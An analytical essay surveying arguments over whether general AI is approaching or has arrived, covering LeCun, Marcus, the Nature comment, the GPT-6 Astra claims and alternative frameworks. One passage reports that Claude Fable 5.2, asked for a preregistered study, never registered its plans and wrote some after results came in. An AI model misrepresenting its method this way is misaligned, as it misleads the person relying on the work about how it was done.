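If he was right, the early researchers were mostly working on the thin layer and could learn little from their successes about how much remained. Experts still misjudge how much remains. Ng suggested in 2016 that AI could probably automate, either then or in the near future, any mental task that takes a person less than a second. Mitchell replies that Ng vastly underestimated how much unconscious perception and thought goes on in that second.

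The paradox gives us a reason to distrust our sense of what is difficult, but that sense could make us too pessimistic about machines as well as too optimistic. If Go seemed to require the highest human thought and turned out to be comparatively easy for machines, then mathematics and physics might turn out to be easy too. Mathematics is open-ended, while Go has a fixed board and a finite number of positions. Even so, Mitchell herself lists complex mathematical problems among the things that have proved relatively easy for machines, and language models have become much better at them since she wrote.

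The tasks on the difficult side of the asymmetry have changed, though Millhouse and colleagues call it "surprisingly resilient". In 2021, Mitchell still counted carrying on a conversation among the hardest challenges for machines. People stop citing a task like that as an example of the paradox once machines can do it, which makes the paradox look more stable than it is.

Dreyfus and Mitchell both think common sense is the obstacle researchers keep running into. Bar-Hillel gave the example of translating "The box was in the pen", said of a child who has just found his toy box. To translate "pen" correctly, the translator has to know that a toy box fits in a playpen but not in a writing pen. Bar-Hillel thought no existing or imaginable program could work this out. In the 1980s, companies built expert systems, programs that applied rules human specialists had written down. These failed in unfamiliar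 situations because the specialists had relied on knowledge they didn't know they were using.

Current language models easily handle the sentence about the pen and new sentences like it, but that doesn't mean they have everything people call common sense. Mitchell includes in common sense an infant's basic grasp of space, time, causality, objects and other agents, along with the ability to abstract and to draw analogies. This list is useful because researchers can test each item. She also notes that the term has become "a kind of umbrella for what's missing" from AI systems. Used that way, common sense is an obstacle nobody could ever overcome, because it would include whatever machines still lacked.

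### What machines have learned to do since

Both critics gave examples of things that machines could not do, and many of them are now out of date.

| Example | Who gave it | Can machines do it now? |
|---|---|---|
| Amateur chess | Dreyfus | Yes, and far better than any person |
| Recognising faces | Dreyfus | Yes, in ordinary conditions |
| Translating languages | Dreyfus | Yes, for everyday purposes in major languages |
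| Table tennis | Dreyfus | Partly: by 2024 a Google DeepMind robot could beat beginners but not advanced players |
| Conversation | Mitchell | Yes, though with errors that people wouldn't make |
| Driving a car | Mitchell | Partly: driverless taxis run in some cities |
| Housekeeping | Mitchell | No, apart from single chores |
| Charades | Marcus, cited by Mitchell | No: a player also needs a body, or something that can stand in for one |

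The systems that now recognise faces and translate run on digital computers, which counts strongly against Dreyfus. Papert quotes him as claiming that major advances in these areas would have to wait for "computers of an entirely different sort". His defenders have some basis for saying that he was really attacking programs that follow explicit rules, and that the new systems learned from examples instead, but the claim Papert quotes is much broader.

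Mitchell's examples have held up better, mainly the ones that involve moving around in the physical world. Even if machines mastered every task in the table, this would not refute the claim that there is no continuum between narrow and general intelligence, because separate systems might have mastered them. Success at these tasks does give us less reason to trust the critics' sense of which tasks are out of reach.

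### LeCun's case against language models

Yann LeCun, the best-known current critic, disagrees with Dreyfus about whether machines can reach general intelligence at all. LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award for his work on neural networks, was chief AI scientist at Meta, and now runs AMI Labs, which is developing an alternative to language models. According to Alliancy's *les LLM ne mèneront pas vers une intelligence humaine* (2026), he told an audience in Paris in September 2026 that language models are not a viable path to human-like intelligence. He thinks most of the industry has chosen the wrong approach. He expects machines to surpass people eventually, but not in the next three years.

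According to French Tech Journal's *Yann LeCun on what comes after LLMs*, LeCun's reasons are that language models can't predict the consequences of their actions, plan, or model the messy real world. He wants to build a "world model", which predicts what will happen next from the present situation and a possible action. In a talk that Brown University (2026) reported, he explained that a system can plan by trying out different actions in such a model and comparing the predicted results. It then carries out the plan that ends closest to its goal.

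In 1994, Chinook played draughts by looking ahead and choosing the best outcome, with the rules of the game as its world model. Nobody can write down the rules of a kitchen, so LeCun's systems have to learn them from video and other data. His design, the Joint Embedding Predictive Architecture (JEPA), predicts an abstract summary of the next situation and ignores details such as the exact colour of every pixel. LeCun's approach still relies on looking ahead and choosing the best outcome, one of the oldest narrow methods, which slightly weakens the case of the more sweeping critics.

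He supports the case with a calculation set out in CafeF's *Lấy ví dụ về một đứa trẻ 4 tuổi*. A large language model trains on 20 to 30 trillion tokens (words or parts of words) of about 3 bytes each, or somewhat under 100 terabytes. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours, or 57.6 million seconds. If the optic nerve carries 2 megabytes a second, the child has taken in about 115 terabytes through the eyes alone, as much data as nearly all the public text on the internet.

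But bytes are a poor measure of how much there is to learn. Most of what the eye sees is the same as what it saw a moment earlier, while text is far less repetitive. Children who are blind from birth also develop general intelligence without any of the 115 terabytes. The calculation is a good reason to think that text leaves a lot out, but it doesn't show that a system needs vision to become generally intelligent. Many current models also train on images as well as text.

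LeCun also objects, in Shaastra's *The future of AI is not LLMs*, that a language model uses a fixed amount of computation to turn an input into an output. This is roughly true of each word it produces. But a model can write out intermediate steps before it answers, as Ng's letter already described, which lets it use more computation on harder problems.

Adam Brown, a physicist at Google DeepMind, defended the present architecture in a debate with LeCun that The Decoder reported. People on Brown's side often point out that a network trained to predict the next word may have to learn about the things the words describe. There is some small-scale evidence for this. Researchers trained a network only on lists of moves in the board game Othello and found that they could read the position of the pieces from its internal activity. An Othello board is much simpler than the physical world, but the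 result makes it hard to argue that sequence prediction can never produce a world model.

The evidence that would count against LeCun depends on which of his claims is being tested. Language Log's *AMI not AGI?* transcribes a 2025 interview in which he said that "just scaling up" language models would not lead to human-level AI. Almost no result could refute this, because almost all developers do more than scale up their models. The claim he made in Paris is easier to refute, since it covers the whole type of technology.

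LeCun has also called language models systems with gigantic memory and retrieval that don't invent new solutions, as Xataka's *El gran baño de realidad de Yann LeCun* reports. At least one result that had appeared by May 2025 counts against this. Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, in which language models propose changes to programs and an automatic test keeps the better ones, found a way to multiply 4×4 matrices of complex numbers in 48 multiplications, one fewer than the method derived from Volker Strassen's 1969 algorithm. LeCun could credit some of this to the testing and selection, but the language models proposed something that nobody had written down for them to retrieve.

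The physical tests have gone better for LeCun. Nam (2026), in *AI pioneer sees Korea's role in developing world model*, reports that he restated Moravec's paradox in Seoul in October, pointing to the lack of robots that match a ten-year-old and of "level 5" cars, which can drive themselves anywhere a person could. Neither seems to have appeared by December 2026. Driverless taxis don't qualify, because they run only in areas and conditions that their operators have prepared for. The absence of such robots is only modest evidence for LeCun's view, since poor hardware and a shortage of training data could also explain it. If somebody does build one, it would count heavily against him if it ran mainly on a language model, and in his favour if it ran on JEPA.

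### Marcus and the list of open problems

Gary Marcus, the psychologist who suggested charades as a harder test than Go, has argued for years that neural networks generalise poorly to cases unlike their training examples. He proposes combining them with explicit symbols and rules. A purely neural system that handled unfamiliar problems as reliably as familiar ones would be evidence against this argument. Marcus also rejects claims that AGI has already arrived.

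No system had clearly done this by December 2026, and the test has become harder to run because leading chatbots are no longer purely neural. They now write and execute code while they work on a problem. Marcus argued in 2025 that their success vindicates his hybrid approach. He has a point, but the neural network determines what code to write, and he had expected human designers to supply more of the symbolic machinery.

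Other critics say that language models have made no progress on certain research problems. They usually cite hierarchical planning, continual learning, learning from video, and learning from small amounts of data.

Hierarchical planning means breaking a goal into parts, breaking those into smaller parts, and changing the plan at the right level when something goes wrong. Going to a wedding abroad involves catching a flight, which involves finding a passport. If the passport has expired, the traveler should renew it, not give up on the wedding. A system that could plan like this for days in unfamiliar surroundings would be evidence against the critics. Programming agents built on language models already do this in a limited way, dividing up a job that would take a person hours, working through the pieces, and revising their approach when a test fails. This refutes the claim that there has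 been no progress, but planning is not solved, because software gives quick and clear feedback that a trip to a wedding doesn't. Papert asked Dreyfus how much progress would refute his claim of stagnation, and the people who write these lists seldom give an answer either.

The critics have a stronger case on continual learning. Progress would mean a system that keeps acquiring skills from its own work after release, without forgetting old ones and without its makers retraining it. Many products can save notes and consult them later, but as of December 2026 no widely used language model appears to update its own weights from its work.

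Learning from small amounts of data is harder to judge as evidence of progress. In few-shot learning, a model can pick up a task from three examples, but only after training on about 30 trillion tokens, which Xataka says would take a person 400,000 years to read at twelve hours a day. A model that learned as well from the amount of language a child hears would be strong evidence against the critics, but nobody appears to have built one.

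## The view that general AI has already arrived

If general AI already exists, the question of whether it is under way is settled. The methods researchers were using just before it appeared did lead to it, and there is no further progress toward it to measure. LeCun would also be wrong about the technology, since the systems people consider general AI are language models.

How much would follow from the arrival of general AI depends on how it is defined. A machine that barely meets an easy definition could still be unable to do most people's jobs, so the arrival tends to mean less when someone dates it earlier.

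### GPT-4 and the comparison with ENIAC

In March 2023, a Microsoft team led by Sébastien Bubeck published "Sparks of Artificial General Intelligence", a report on an early version of OpenAI's GPT-4. The team gave the model unusual tasks that seemed unlikely to be in its training data. When they asked how to stack a book, nine eggs, a laptop, a bottle and a nail, for example, its answer included laying the eggs out in a grid on the book and resting the laptop on them. They concluded that one could reasonably view GPT-4 as an early and incomplete version of AGI. The report couldn't settle the matter, because Microsoft was a major investor in OpenAI and the team couldn't search the training data for similar puzzles.

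Later that year, the computer scientists Agüera y Arcas, of Google, and Norvig, of Stanford, went further in *Artificial General Intelligence Is Already Here*. They predicted that people would eventually recognise the models of 2023 as the first true examples of AGI. They compared these models to ENIAC, the 1945 machine now regarded as the first general-purpose electronic computer. ENIAC was slow and unreliable, but its users could program it with loops and conditional instructions, which earlier calculating machines lacked. Later computers were far better than ENIAC but no more general.

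Agüera y Arcas and Norvig thought language models had become general in a similar way. The models could handle any topic people had written about online, many kinds of task, dozens of languages, and images or sound as well as text. They could also learn a task from a description or a few examples in the prompt. Agüera y Arcas and Norvig considered this last ability the most important because it lets a model do things its designers never envisioned. Engineers had chosen all of a narrow system's tasks in advance, even when it had several.

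The comparison with ENIAC assumes that the models' shortcomings in 2023 were like ENIAC's limited speed and memory. Given enough time and storage, a general-purpose computer can carry out any computation that another computer can, so ENIAC's faults were only matters of degree. No theorem shows the same for language models. If a model cannot keep learning from its own work, it may be more like the older machines that lacked conditional instructions, and making it faster would not help.

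The authors also answered critics who say that a real AGI must work in a particular way, such as by manipulating symbols. They replied that passing a well-constructed test should be enough, and that if it isn't, someone should amend the test. This is reasonable, and they applied it to their own side by conceding that models could pass law and medical exams without being qualified to practise, partly because developers often tuned them to the type of question on the exam. But it sometimes allows people to make a test harder after a machine has passed it, which believers in AGI often accuse critics of doing.

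In September 2026, Agüera y Arcas gave Musser a simpler version of the argument, that language is an "AGI-complete" task, echoing the older term "AI-complete". He reasons that a model has to learn a lot about the world to predict the next word well, as LeCun's opponents also argue. Musser points out that people with brain damage can lose their language and still play chess or do mathematics, so language and reasoning are separable in humans. Agüera y Arcas replies that they are not cleanly separable in the models. That explains how training on words could produce abilities beyond language, but not how extensive those abilities would be.

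### The argument in *Nature*

In February 2026, the journal *Nature* published a comment by Eddy Keming Chen, Mikhail Belkin, Leon Bergen and David Danks, whose fields include philosophy, linguistics and computer science. They use a common definition of general intelligence, the ability to do almost all the cognitive tasks a human can. According to Johnson, who described the comment for the University of California, they look for breadth across areas such as mathematics, language and practical reasoning, and depth within each. They don't require perfection, mastery of every field, humanlike thinking or superhuman ability.

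Their standard of evidence is the one people use on each other. Nobody looks inside a colleague's head to check that she understands something. We judge by what she says and does, and our confidence grows as the evidence does. The four authors sort this evidence into three tiers:

- **Turing-test level:** basic literacy and adequate conversation.
- **Expert level:** gold-medal performance at olympiads, PhD-level problems in several fields, and competent creative and practical reasoning.
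- **Superhuman level:** revolutionary scientific discoveries.

They think the leading models have reached the first two tiers. In a 2025 experiment at their own university, judges took GPT-4.5 for the human 73% of the time. They argue that the third tier can't be a requirement for general intelligence, since very few people reach it.

Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?* quotes several of Chen and his co-authors' answers to objections, which philosophers criticized in the comments. The most disputed answer was that general intelligence doesn't require a body. Chen and his co-authors call that requirement an anthropocentric bias, since we would think an alien intelligent even if we knew it only by radio, and Stephen Hawking interacted with the world almost entirely through text and synthesised speech. Daniel Story replied that their own definition is anthropocentric, because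 it requires the ability to do nearly all of a set of tasks that humans can do. The alien might be intelligent without that ability. Chen and his co-authors could respond that controlling a body isn't a cognitive task, but their conclusion would then cover less than their definition seemed to.

They also deny that intelligence requires autonomy. If the Oracle of Delphi gave accurate answers, it would be intelligent even if it spoke only when asked a question. That seems right about intelligence in general. But much of people's mental work is noticing that something has gone wrong before anyone asks, and such an oracle can't do that, however good its answers are.

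They answer the complaint that models need far more data than children do by saying that a chess master who took ten years to reach a given level plays as well as one who took a single year. This is true of chess skill, but the argument fails for general intelligence, which includes the ability to learn new things. If two people play equally well but one learns ten times faster, we would expect her to do better at a new game.

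On false statements, they say that humans also have false memories and often assert them confidently. One commenter answered that a philosophy professor can usually tell you which of her answers might be wrong, while a language model's errors are hard to predict.

Tim Maudlin, a philosopher of physics, attacked the standard of evidence itself. In principle, a big enough look-up table could hold a conversation by storing a suitable reply to everything anyone might say, but nobody would call it intelligent. If an exchange can contain any 100 words from a vocabulary of 10,000, the table would have to cover 10⁴⁰⁰ possible exchanges, far more than the roughly 10⁸⁰ atoms in the observable universe.

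The table's size is very relevant as evidence, because it lets us rule out the table whenever a real machine talks sensibly. Maudlin considers the size irrelevant, and he is right that intelligence cannot consist of behaviour, but his other argument is better. A glance is normally enough to identify fruit in a shop, but not if we know that people have been making things that look like fruit. Developers train language models to continue text that humans wrote, so a model would probably sound human whether or not it had general intelligence. A good conversation is therefore weaker evidence of general intelligence in a model than in a stranger on a train. This weakens the first tier of evidence more than the second, because sounding like a mathematician isn't enough to solve a new olympiad problem.

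### Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus

In *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus expand on a short reply they published in *Nature*. They say that "AGI" originally meant robust, flexible competence in a wide range of environments, including unfamiliar ones, and that people who announce its arrival have replaced this standard with good results on tests. The history only partly supports their claim. Gubrud's 1997 definition was about replacing human minds in industry and war, and Musser thinks AI met some of the older definitions several years ago, but the definition in Goertzel and Pennachin's book supports them.

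Quattrociocchi and colleagues also argue that test results are a poor guide to how models perform outside the tests. Developers sometimes train models on the tests themselves, or on artificial data that closely resembles them. Quattrociocchi and colleagues cite a 2025 medical study in which models stayed accurate even when key information was missing from the question, which suggests that the models were getting the answers some other way. Small changes to the questions also made the models' answers unstable.

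Their economic evidence is weaker. They cite an estimate by the economist Daron Acemoglu that AI would raise productivity by no more than 0.66% over ten years, and reports that only a minority of firms see meaningful returns. But firms can take years to reorganise around a new technology, so returns could be low even if the machines were very capable. Some of the workplace studies they cite date from 2023, well before the models in dispute.

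In another, more useful experiment they cite, researchers asked people and language models to rate the reliability of news sources under identical conditions. The final ratings often matched, but when the evidence was thin or conflicting, people tended to lower their confidence or decline to judge, while the models kept giving confident verdicts. Quattrociocchi and colleagues argue from this that intelligence should not be judged by behaviour, because similar answers can come from very different processes. But overconfidence is a behaviour, and the researchers found it by testing. Chen and his co-authors could accept the result and keep their method, but they would have to explain why being badly wrong about one's own uncertainty is compatible with expert-level reasoning.

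### The announcements after Astra

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reports that the company's president, Greg Brockman, told reporters that people looking back in a few years would probably date the creation of AGI to about this time, and said "I think it might be about this model". He was vaguer before the launch, in Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, where he said that the previous model, Astra or the next one would cross most people's threshold. He admitted that OpenAI had once expected a moment that everyone would recognise as AGI, and that it hadn't happened that way. OpenAI did not formally claim AGI in its launch materials, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra revives AGI debate as autonomy, cyber skills improve*.

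Three days later, Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chip maker Nvidia, wrote on X that "AGI has arrived". He was replying to the head of the company that built OpenAI's data centre in Abilene, Texas, who had just called the town "the birthplace of AGI". The Next Web's *Jensen Huang says AGI has arrived, and 400,000 more GPUs are coming* (2026) notes that Nvidia had put $30 billion into OpenAI in February and that the new model had been trained on Nvidia's chips.

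Neither Brockman nor Huang named a test Astra had passed that would show it was AGI. The Next Web thinks Brockman had the definition in OpenAI's charter in mind, but a definition isn't a test. Huang didn't give a definition, though he had in March, when he first said that AGI had been achieved. R&D World reports that he meant an AI agent that could make a briefly popular app worth a billion dollars, and that he put the odds of 100,000 such agents building Nvidia at zero. Marcus called the September post an attempt to take over a scientific question "by corporate fiat". Huang's interests gave him good reason to say that AGI had arrived whether or not it had. That doesn't make him wrong, but it means his statement is almost no evidence that AGI has arrived.

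By late November the claims had grown. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, announced on 20 November that he and Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, a famous nineteenth-century conjecture with consequences for how prime numbers are distributed. El Cronista's *Elon Musk, Tesla and SpaceX chief, on AI* reports that two days later Musk declared that superintelligence had arrived, without saying which model he meant. LeCun called this a strange kind of superintelligence and repeated his point about self-driving cars, adding that most 17-year-olds learn to drive in about 20 hours.

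If the proof holds up, it is evidence that a model has reached the third tier described in the *Nature* article, which the article did not claim for any model. The proof would be an extraordinary achievement even as a collaboration. But it would be an achievement in mathematics, which the critics never said the models were bad at.

### The AGI Society's comparison

The AGI Society, a body for researchers in the field, tried to supply the missing tests. Its *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI*, published on 10 September 2026, compared Astra's results against the tests for general intelligence proposed since 1950. It began by noting that no empirical test of AGI is generally accepted. For some of the proposed tests, the only results came from earlier GPT models, and for others, nobody had tested Astra directly.

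| Test | What a system has to do | Evidence on Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation game (Turing) | Converse as a human would | From earlier GPT models only |
| Lovelace Test | Create something its designers can't explain by its design | From earlier GPT models only |
| ARC-AGI-3 | Work out the rules and goals of unfamiliar games | 62.7% or 99.9%, depending on the software around the model |
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | Solve very hard mathematics problems | 97.6% |
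| OSWorld 2.0 | Operate a computer | 72.6% |
| Agents' Last Exam | Do realistic office tasks | 59.3% |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | Work through a command line | 57.9% |
| Humanity's Last Exam | Answer expert questions, with tools | 57.2% |
| AutomationBench | Automate work that has many steps | 41.4% |

ARC Prize, which runs ARC-AGI-3, said that even a perfect score on that test would not prove AGI. In the table, Astra generally scores lower on tests that resemble a working day than on FrontierMath. The percentages aren't comparable because the tests differ in difficulty. Still, a score of 41.4% on multi-step work is hard to reconcile with Astra outperforming humans at most economically valuable work.

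The Society also discussed a proposed solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, an open question about the equations of fluid flow. OpenAI announced it within days of these claims, and said that a more capable internal model had produced the proof and that Astra had only helped to formalise and check it. The Society therefore warned against crediting one system with the work of several. The same mistake would make Chinook, Deep Blue and Watson, which were separate systems, look like one machine gaining a wider range of abilities.

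Diario TI's *¿Es GPT-6 Astra una AGI?* reports that the Society concluded the published evidence did not yet justify calling Astra AGI. This leaves open whether Astra is AGI, since it might pass or fail the tests that nobody has run.

Another test in the comparison comes from Marcus and the policy researcher Miles Brundage, who listed ten very different tasks and agreed that success at eight would be strong evidence of generality. Forrester objects in *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent* that several of these tasks require something closer to superintelligence. That may be true, but Marcus and Brundage did say in advance what would count. Forrester's analysts classed Astra as an early form of competent AGI because it can learn, collaborate and build tools. According to Diario TI, they also conceded that it learns only within a session and that its collaboration is still unreliable.

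### The same model, two verdicts

People on both sides often compare machines with humans, but they have different humans in mind. Chen and his co-authors ask whether a model is as broadly able as an individual person, and every individual is bad at many things. In *Do we already have AGI?*, Todd points out that employers hire people who are good at the job, so he compares models with skilled people at each task.

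Todd's case doesn't rest entirely on that choice. Writing before Astra, he listed things the models did worse than almost anyone. They couldn't manage a project lasting more than a couple of days, such as getting a contractor to decorate a bathroom, or run a vending machine while customers tried to scam them. They were poor at learning from more than about a week of experience and at judging how confident to be. He also included simple web navigation, but Astra is much better at this than its predecessors, so some of the list is out of date. Some people reply that the models already have the raw intelligence and need only the right software around them. Todd answers that AGI doesn't exist until someone builds that software.

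People can reach both verdicts from the same facts about a newer model, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2. In One Useful Thing's *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, Ethan Mollick, a professor of entrepreneurship, describes several jobs he gave it. It turned a small programmable keyboard into a games console on the first attempt, although he could find no public instructions for doing so. It read public agendas from 201 local governments and designed a business around them that would have impressed him if a team of MBA students had produced it. It also rebuilt a notoriously hard literature course that W. H. Auden taught in 1941, and wrote an economics paper on what happens when governments change the fee for registering a company.

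The paper was clever. It ran to 182 pages because Fable added analysis in response to every criticism and never cut anything. Mollick had asked for a preregistered study, in which researchers publish their plan before they see the results. Fable never registered its plans, and wrote some of them after earlier results had come in. Its first version of the Auden course was accurate but joyless, and its next was childish. Mollick had to point out both problems. He stopped the business project before finding out whether Fable could run the business.

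The work is impressive if the standard is the breadth of an individual person. Very few people could do all of this, and many intelligent people also write papers that are too long. It is weaker evidence of reliability, because Mollick had to catch the mistakes and no human has fully checked the paper. Mollick called the model "almost" AGI, or "Jagged AGI", meaning that it is excellent at some things and well below human level at others. His definition covered only intellectual tasks that people do on a computer.

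The comparison with an individual person leaves out the ability to learn. A 17-year-old who can't drive is still generally intelligent, mainly because she could learn. (One of LeCun's critics pointed out that she has also had 17 years of training.) People can often pick up a missing skill by practicing, but when a language model still lacks one after reading the instructions and making some notes, its developers usually have to train it again.

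The definition of general AI used here includes the ability to learn, so a system can have gaps and still qualify if it can fill them. If a model worked in an unfamiliar job for six months without being retrained and improved as a new employee would, that would be strong evidence that general AI has arrived. Brockman, Huang and Musk did not point to anything like that.

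## The view that the line between narrow and general AI is the mistake

People who disagree about whether Astra is AGI usually use the same scale, with narrow programs like Deep Blue at one end, people further along, and superintelligence beyond them. Several groups of researchers reject that scale but have different ideas about what should replace it.

### Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence

Magnus Carlsen may be the best human chess player in history, and ordinary chess software beats him easily. In *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, Goldfeder, Wyder, LeCun and colleagues (2026) conclude that he is good at chess only by human standards, because humans are bad at chess. They think evolution made people good at what survival required, such as moving around, seeing and planning, and that we call these skills "general" because we can't perceive our own blind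 spots.

Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, had objected to this claim in December 2025, and Musk sided with him. Hassabis accused LeCun of confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence. He thinks a brain is general because it could learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data. Goldfeder and colleagues reply that real brains have limited time and memory, so they can handle only a tiny fraction of possible problems.

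The fraction is correct, but it is a strange criticism of people. A rule that gives an answer for every combination of 100 yes-or-no inputs has to cover 2¹⁰⁰ combinations, or about 10³⁰. Most such rules have no pattern, so the only way to learn one is to memorise every answer. No brain or computer could do that, so if generality required it, nothing could be general.

Most definitions of AGI require only the tasks that people can do, or fewer. Goldfeder and colleagues call these definitions inconsistent because they are presented as general but cover only some tasks. This is mostly an objection to the term, but they answer that the term matters when it names the goal of a whole field, because it encourages researchers to imitate people.

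They would replace the goal with Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence (SAI), a system that can learn to outdo people at anything people can do, and can also learn useful tasks that people can't. They measure it by how quickly it learns new skills. An SAI system would also count as general AI under any definition that accepts the ability to learn a task in place of already being able to do it, so the two goals are closer than the argument suggests.

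Someone who adopts SAI would ask whether machines are getting faster at learning new tasks. Deep Blue's win would count for very little, because its designers did most of the adapting. But Goldfeder and colleagues don't settle what "faster" means. Suppose a program learns a board game in an afternoon by playing ten million games against itself, while a person takes ten years and 10,000 games to play as well. The program learned in far less time but needed a thousand times as many games. Goldfeder and colleagues also leave open which tasks count as useful.

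Their other argument is that specialists will beat generalists. They cite the "No Free Lunch" theorem, under which no learning method beats any other on average across all possible problems. Suppose a learner sees three digits, each 0 or 1, and has to predict the fourth. If all 16 sequences of four digits are equally likely, the fourth digit is 0 half the time whatever came before, so every prediction rule is right half the time. But real problems aren't a random sample of all possible problems, and many have a lot in common. The theorem rules out a method that is best at everything, but not a system that does nearly everything people can.

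They conclude that the AI that folds our proteins should not be the one that folds our laundry. This is plausible, and AlphaFold, DeepMind's system for predicting protein shapes, succeeded by concentrating on one problem. However, they accept that a broad system might match the specialist if it contained specialised parts. Some large models already work this way, sending each input to a few of their many subnetworks. If a broad system can specialise internally, the advantages of specialisation are a weak argument against building one.

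### Strange intelligence

In *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, the philosophers Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026) object to the scale from narrow to general. They define intelligence as the capacity to use information to achieve goals in environments, and call it more general when it covers a wider range of goals and environments. There are many possible goals and environments and no natural way to weight them, so any single score depends on an arbitrary choice of weights. An equally reasonable choice could produce a very different score.

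Some invented scores out of 100 show the problem:

| | Chess | Written work | Housework | Average with equal weights | Average with weights of 5%, 85% and 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess engine | 100 | 0 | 0 | 33 | 5 |
| Language model | 50 | 80 | 5 | 45 | 71 |
| Person | 20 | 60 | 90 | 57 | 61 |

The person comes out ahead of the language model if the three tasks count equally, but behind it if written work counts most. Neither weighting is wrong, so whether AI has reached human level may have no answer until somebody says which tasks matter and how much.

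But the language model beats the chess engine on both weightings. If the other two tasks count equally, chess would have to make up about 46% of the total before the engine came out ahead, and hardly anyone would give it that much weight. So the choice of weights is a serious problem for comparing a language model with a person, but much less of one for comparing it with a chess engine. Chilson and Schwitzgebel accept that chess machines are narrower than people by almost any plausible measure. They deny only that there is a sharp break between narrow and general.

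They build on the philosopher Susan Schneider, who calls today's chatbots "savant systems" because of the uneven abilities that Mollick calls "jagged". Schneider uses "strict AGI" for a machine that behaves just like a normal human on ordinary cognitive tasks. To meet that standard, developers would have to fix all of a chatbot's weaknesses and also make it worse at some things. Machines could therefore become superintelligent without resembling an ordinary person, and anyone waiting for a humanlike machine as a warning might never see one.

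This is a good objection to strict AGI, but it doesn't refute the idea of a scale. Two hikers can climb a mountain by different routes and both pass the three-quarter mark. Chilson and Schwitzgebel go further, because they think this mountain has no well-defined summit or three-quarter mark.

Researchers can make an image classifier label an image as something completely different by changing it in ways people can't see. Chilson and Schwitzgebel compare such errors to optical illusions, which nobody takes as proof that humans lack general intelligence. Critics, including Marcus, have taken the errors as evidence that these systems have only a superficial grasp of what they classify. But in 2019, Andrew Ilyas and his colleagues found that classifiers were responding consistently to real features of the images that people don't notice. Chilson and Schwitzgebel conclude that neither one bizarre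 failure nor one high IQ score can show whether a system has general intelligence.

This is sensible advice about single results, but it shouldn't excuse a pattern of failures. An illusion rarely stops a person from doing a job, but a model that regularly fails to recognize when a task is beyond its ability will do badly at many goals in many environments, which is what their own definition of intelligence measures.

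If Chilson and Schwitzgebel are right, nobody can say whether the gap to general AI is shrinking without first specifying which goals and environments matter. The useful evidence would be a profile of what a system can and can't do, and a superhuman result would add one entry to it.

### The three engineers

Ruchira Dhar, Ninell Oldenburg and Anders Søgaard of the University of Copenhagen, in *On the Measure of a Model* (2025), want to keep the idea of generality and stop talking about intelligence. They separate three assumptions that people make when they test AI systems. The first, generality, is that a good system is one that performs well across a wide range of tasks. The second, stability, is that a fixed set of tasks will go on representing everything that matters. The third, realism, is that systems perform well because they have an inner quantity called intelligence.

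They define a model's generality as its average performance on tasks drawn at random from some environment:

generality of *M* = average of *f*(*t*) over tasks *t* drawn from *Q*

Here *f*(*t*) is the model's score on a task, from 0 to 1, and *Q* gives the probability of each task. If *Q* contains 1,000 equally likely tasks, a chess engine that scores 1 at chess and 0 at everything else has a generality of 0.001. A model that scores 0.5 on every task has a generality of 0.5. Neither figure depends on how the system works internally.

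To show that generality doesn't require the other two assumptions, they imagine three engineers who each build a robot to play handball, badminton and polo. The generality engineer improves the robot's average performance across all three sports, and the robot learns something flexible enough to work for each. The stability engineer decides in advance that only handball and badminton matter, so the robot plays those well and fails at polo. The realism engineer tries to give the robot an "athletic intelligence" that will make it good at every sport, but the sports make incompatible demands that no single ability can satisfy.

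Dhar and colleagues decided how each robot turns out, so the story illustrates their position but is not evidence for it. The story is also unfair to the stability engineer, whose robot is the only one that never practised polo. A fairer test would use a sport that none of the robots had practised, such as hockey. If the first robot did well, we would want to know what had carried over from the other sports, and that might closely resemble athletic intelligence.

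A related problem is that every neural network satisfies their formal definition of realism. The definition requires a finite list of numbers inside the model from which its score on every task follows, and a network's weights are such a list. Realism is an interesting claim only if a few numbers are enough, and researchers can test that by looking for a general factor, a single dimension behind scores on many different tests.

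Dhar and colleagues admit that an average can mislead, since a system that fails only on trivial tasks can have the same average as one that fails only on the hardest. They therefore add a measure of generality, which is 1 divided by the spread of a system's successes over levels of difficulty. For a system that solves everything up to difficulty *a* and nothing harder, the square of the spread is *a*³/12. A system that stops at difficulty 2 therefore gets about 1.2, while one that goes on to difficulty 8 gets about 0.15. The simple average is the better measure, because this formula rates the second system as eight times less general even though it can do everything the first can and much more.

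To estimate that average, researchers need many tasks, not just many questions. Suppose a model's scores vary from task to task with a standard deviation of 0.4. An average over 25 randomly chosen tasks will typically be off by about 0.08, and an average over 100 tasks by about 0.04. Another thousand questions on the same 25 tasks would give more precise scores for those tasks but wouldn't show how the model does on others.

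On this account, general AI is getting closer if average scores on a fair sample of tasks are rising. But someone has to choose *Q*, and if *Q* were almost entirely chess, Deep Blue would count as very general. Dhar and colleagues ask for a "diverse and representative" sample. A company can choose one that represents its own work, but there is no obvious way to choose one that represents everything people do.

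### Comprehensive AI Services

All these people are still judging one system at a time. Eric Drexler, then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, suggested that a large collection of systems could have general intelligence even if each system was fairly narrow. *Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler, 2019) calls this Comprehensive AI Services (CAIS), where a service is a task that a system performs for a person or another system. In a talk that January, *The Comprehensive AI Services framework* (Drexler, 2019), he said that "comprehensive" in CAIS has the same role as "general" in AGI.

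He pictures the services as tiles covering a space of possible tasks, with similar tasks close together. When a request comes in, software turns it into a list of numbers that marks its position in the space, then sends it to the nearest suitable service. A request to translate a contract goes to a translator. If a farmer wants to identify a crop disease from photographs and no service can do it, the request goes to a slower and more expensive service that develops new ones. That service might collect labelled photographs, train a classifier and add it to the existing services. If it fails, the request goes to automated researchers that can look for new methods.

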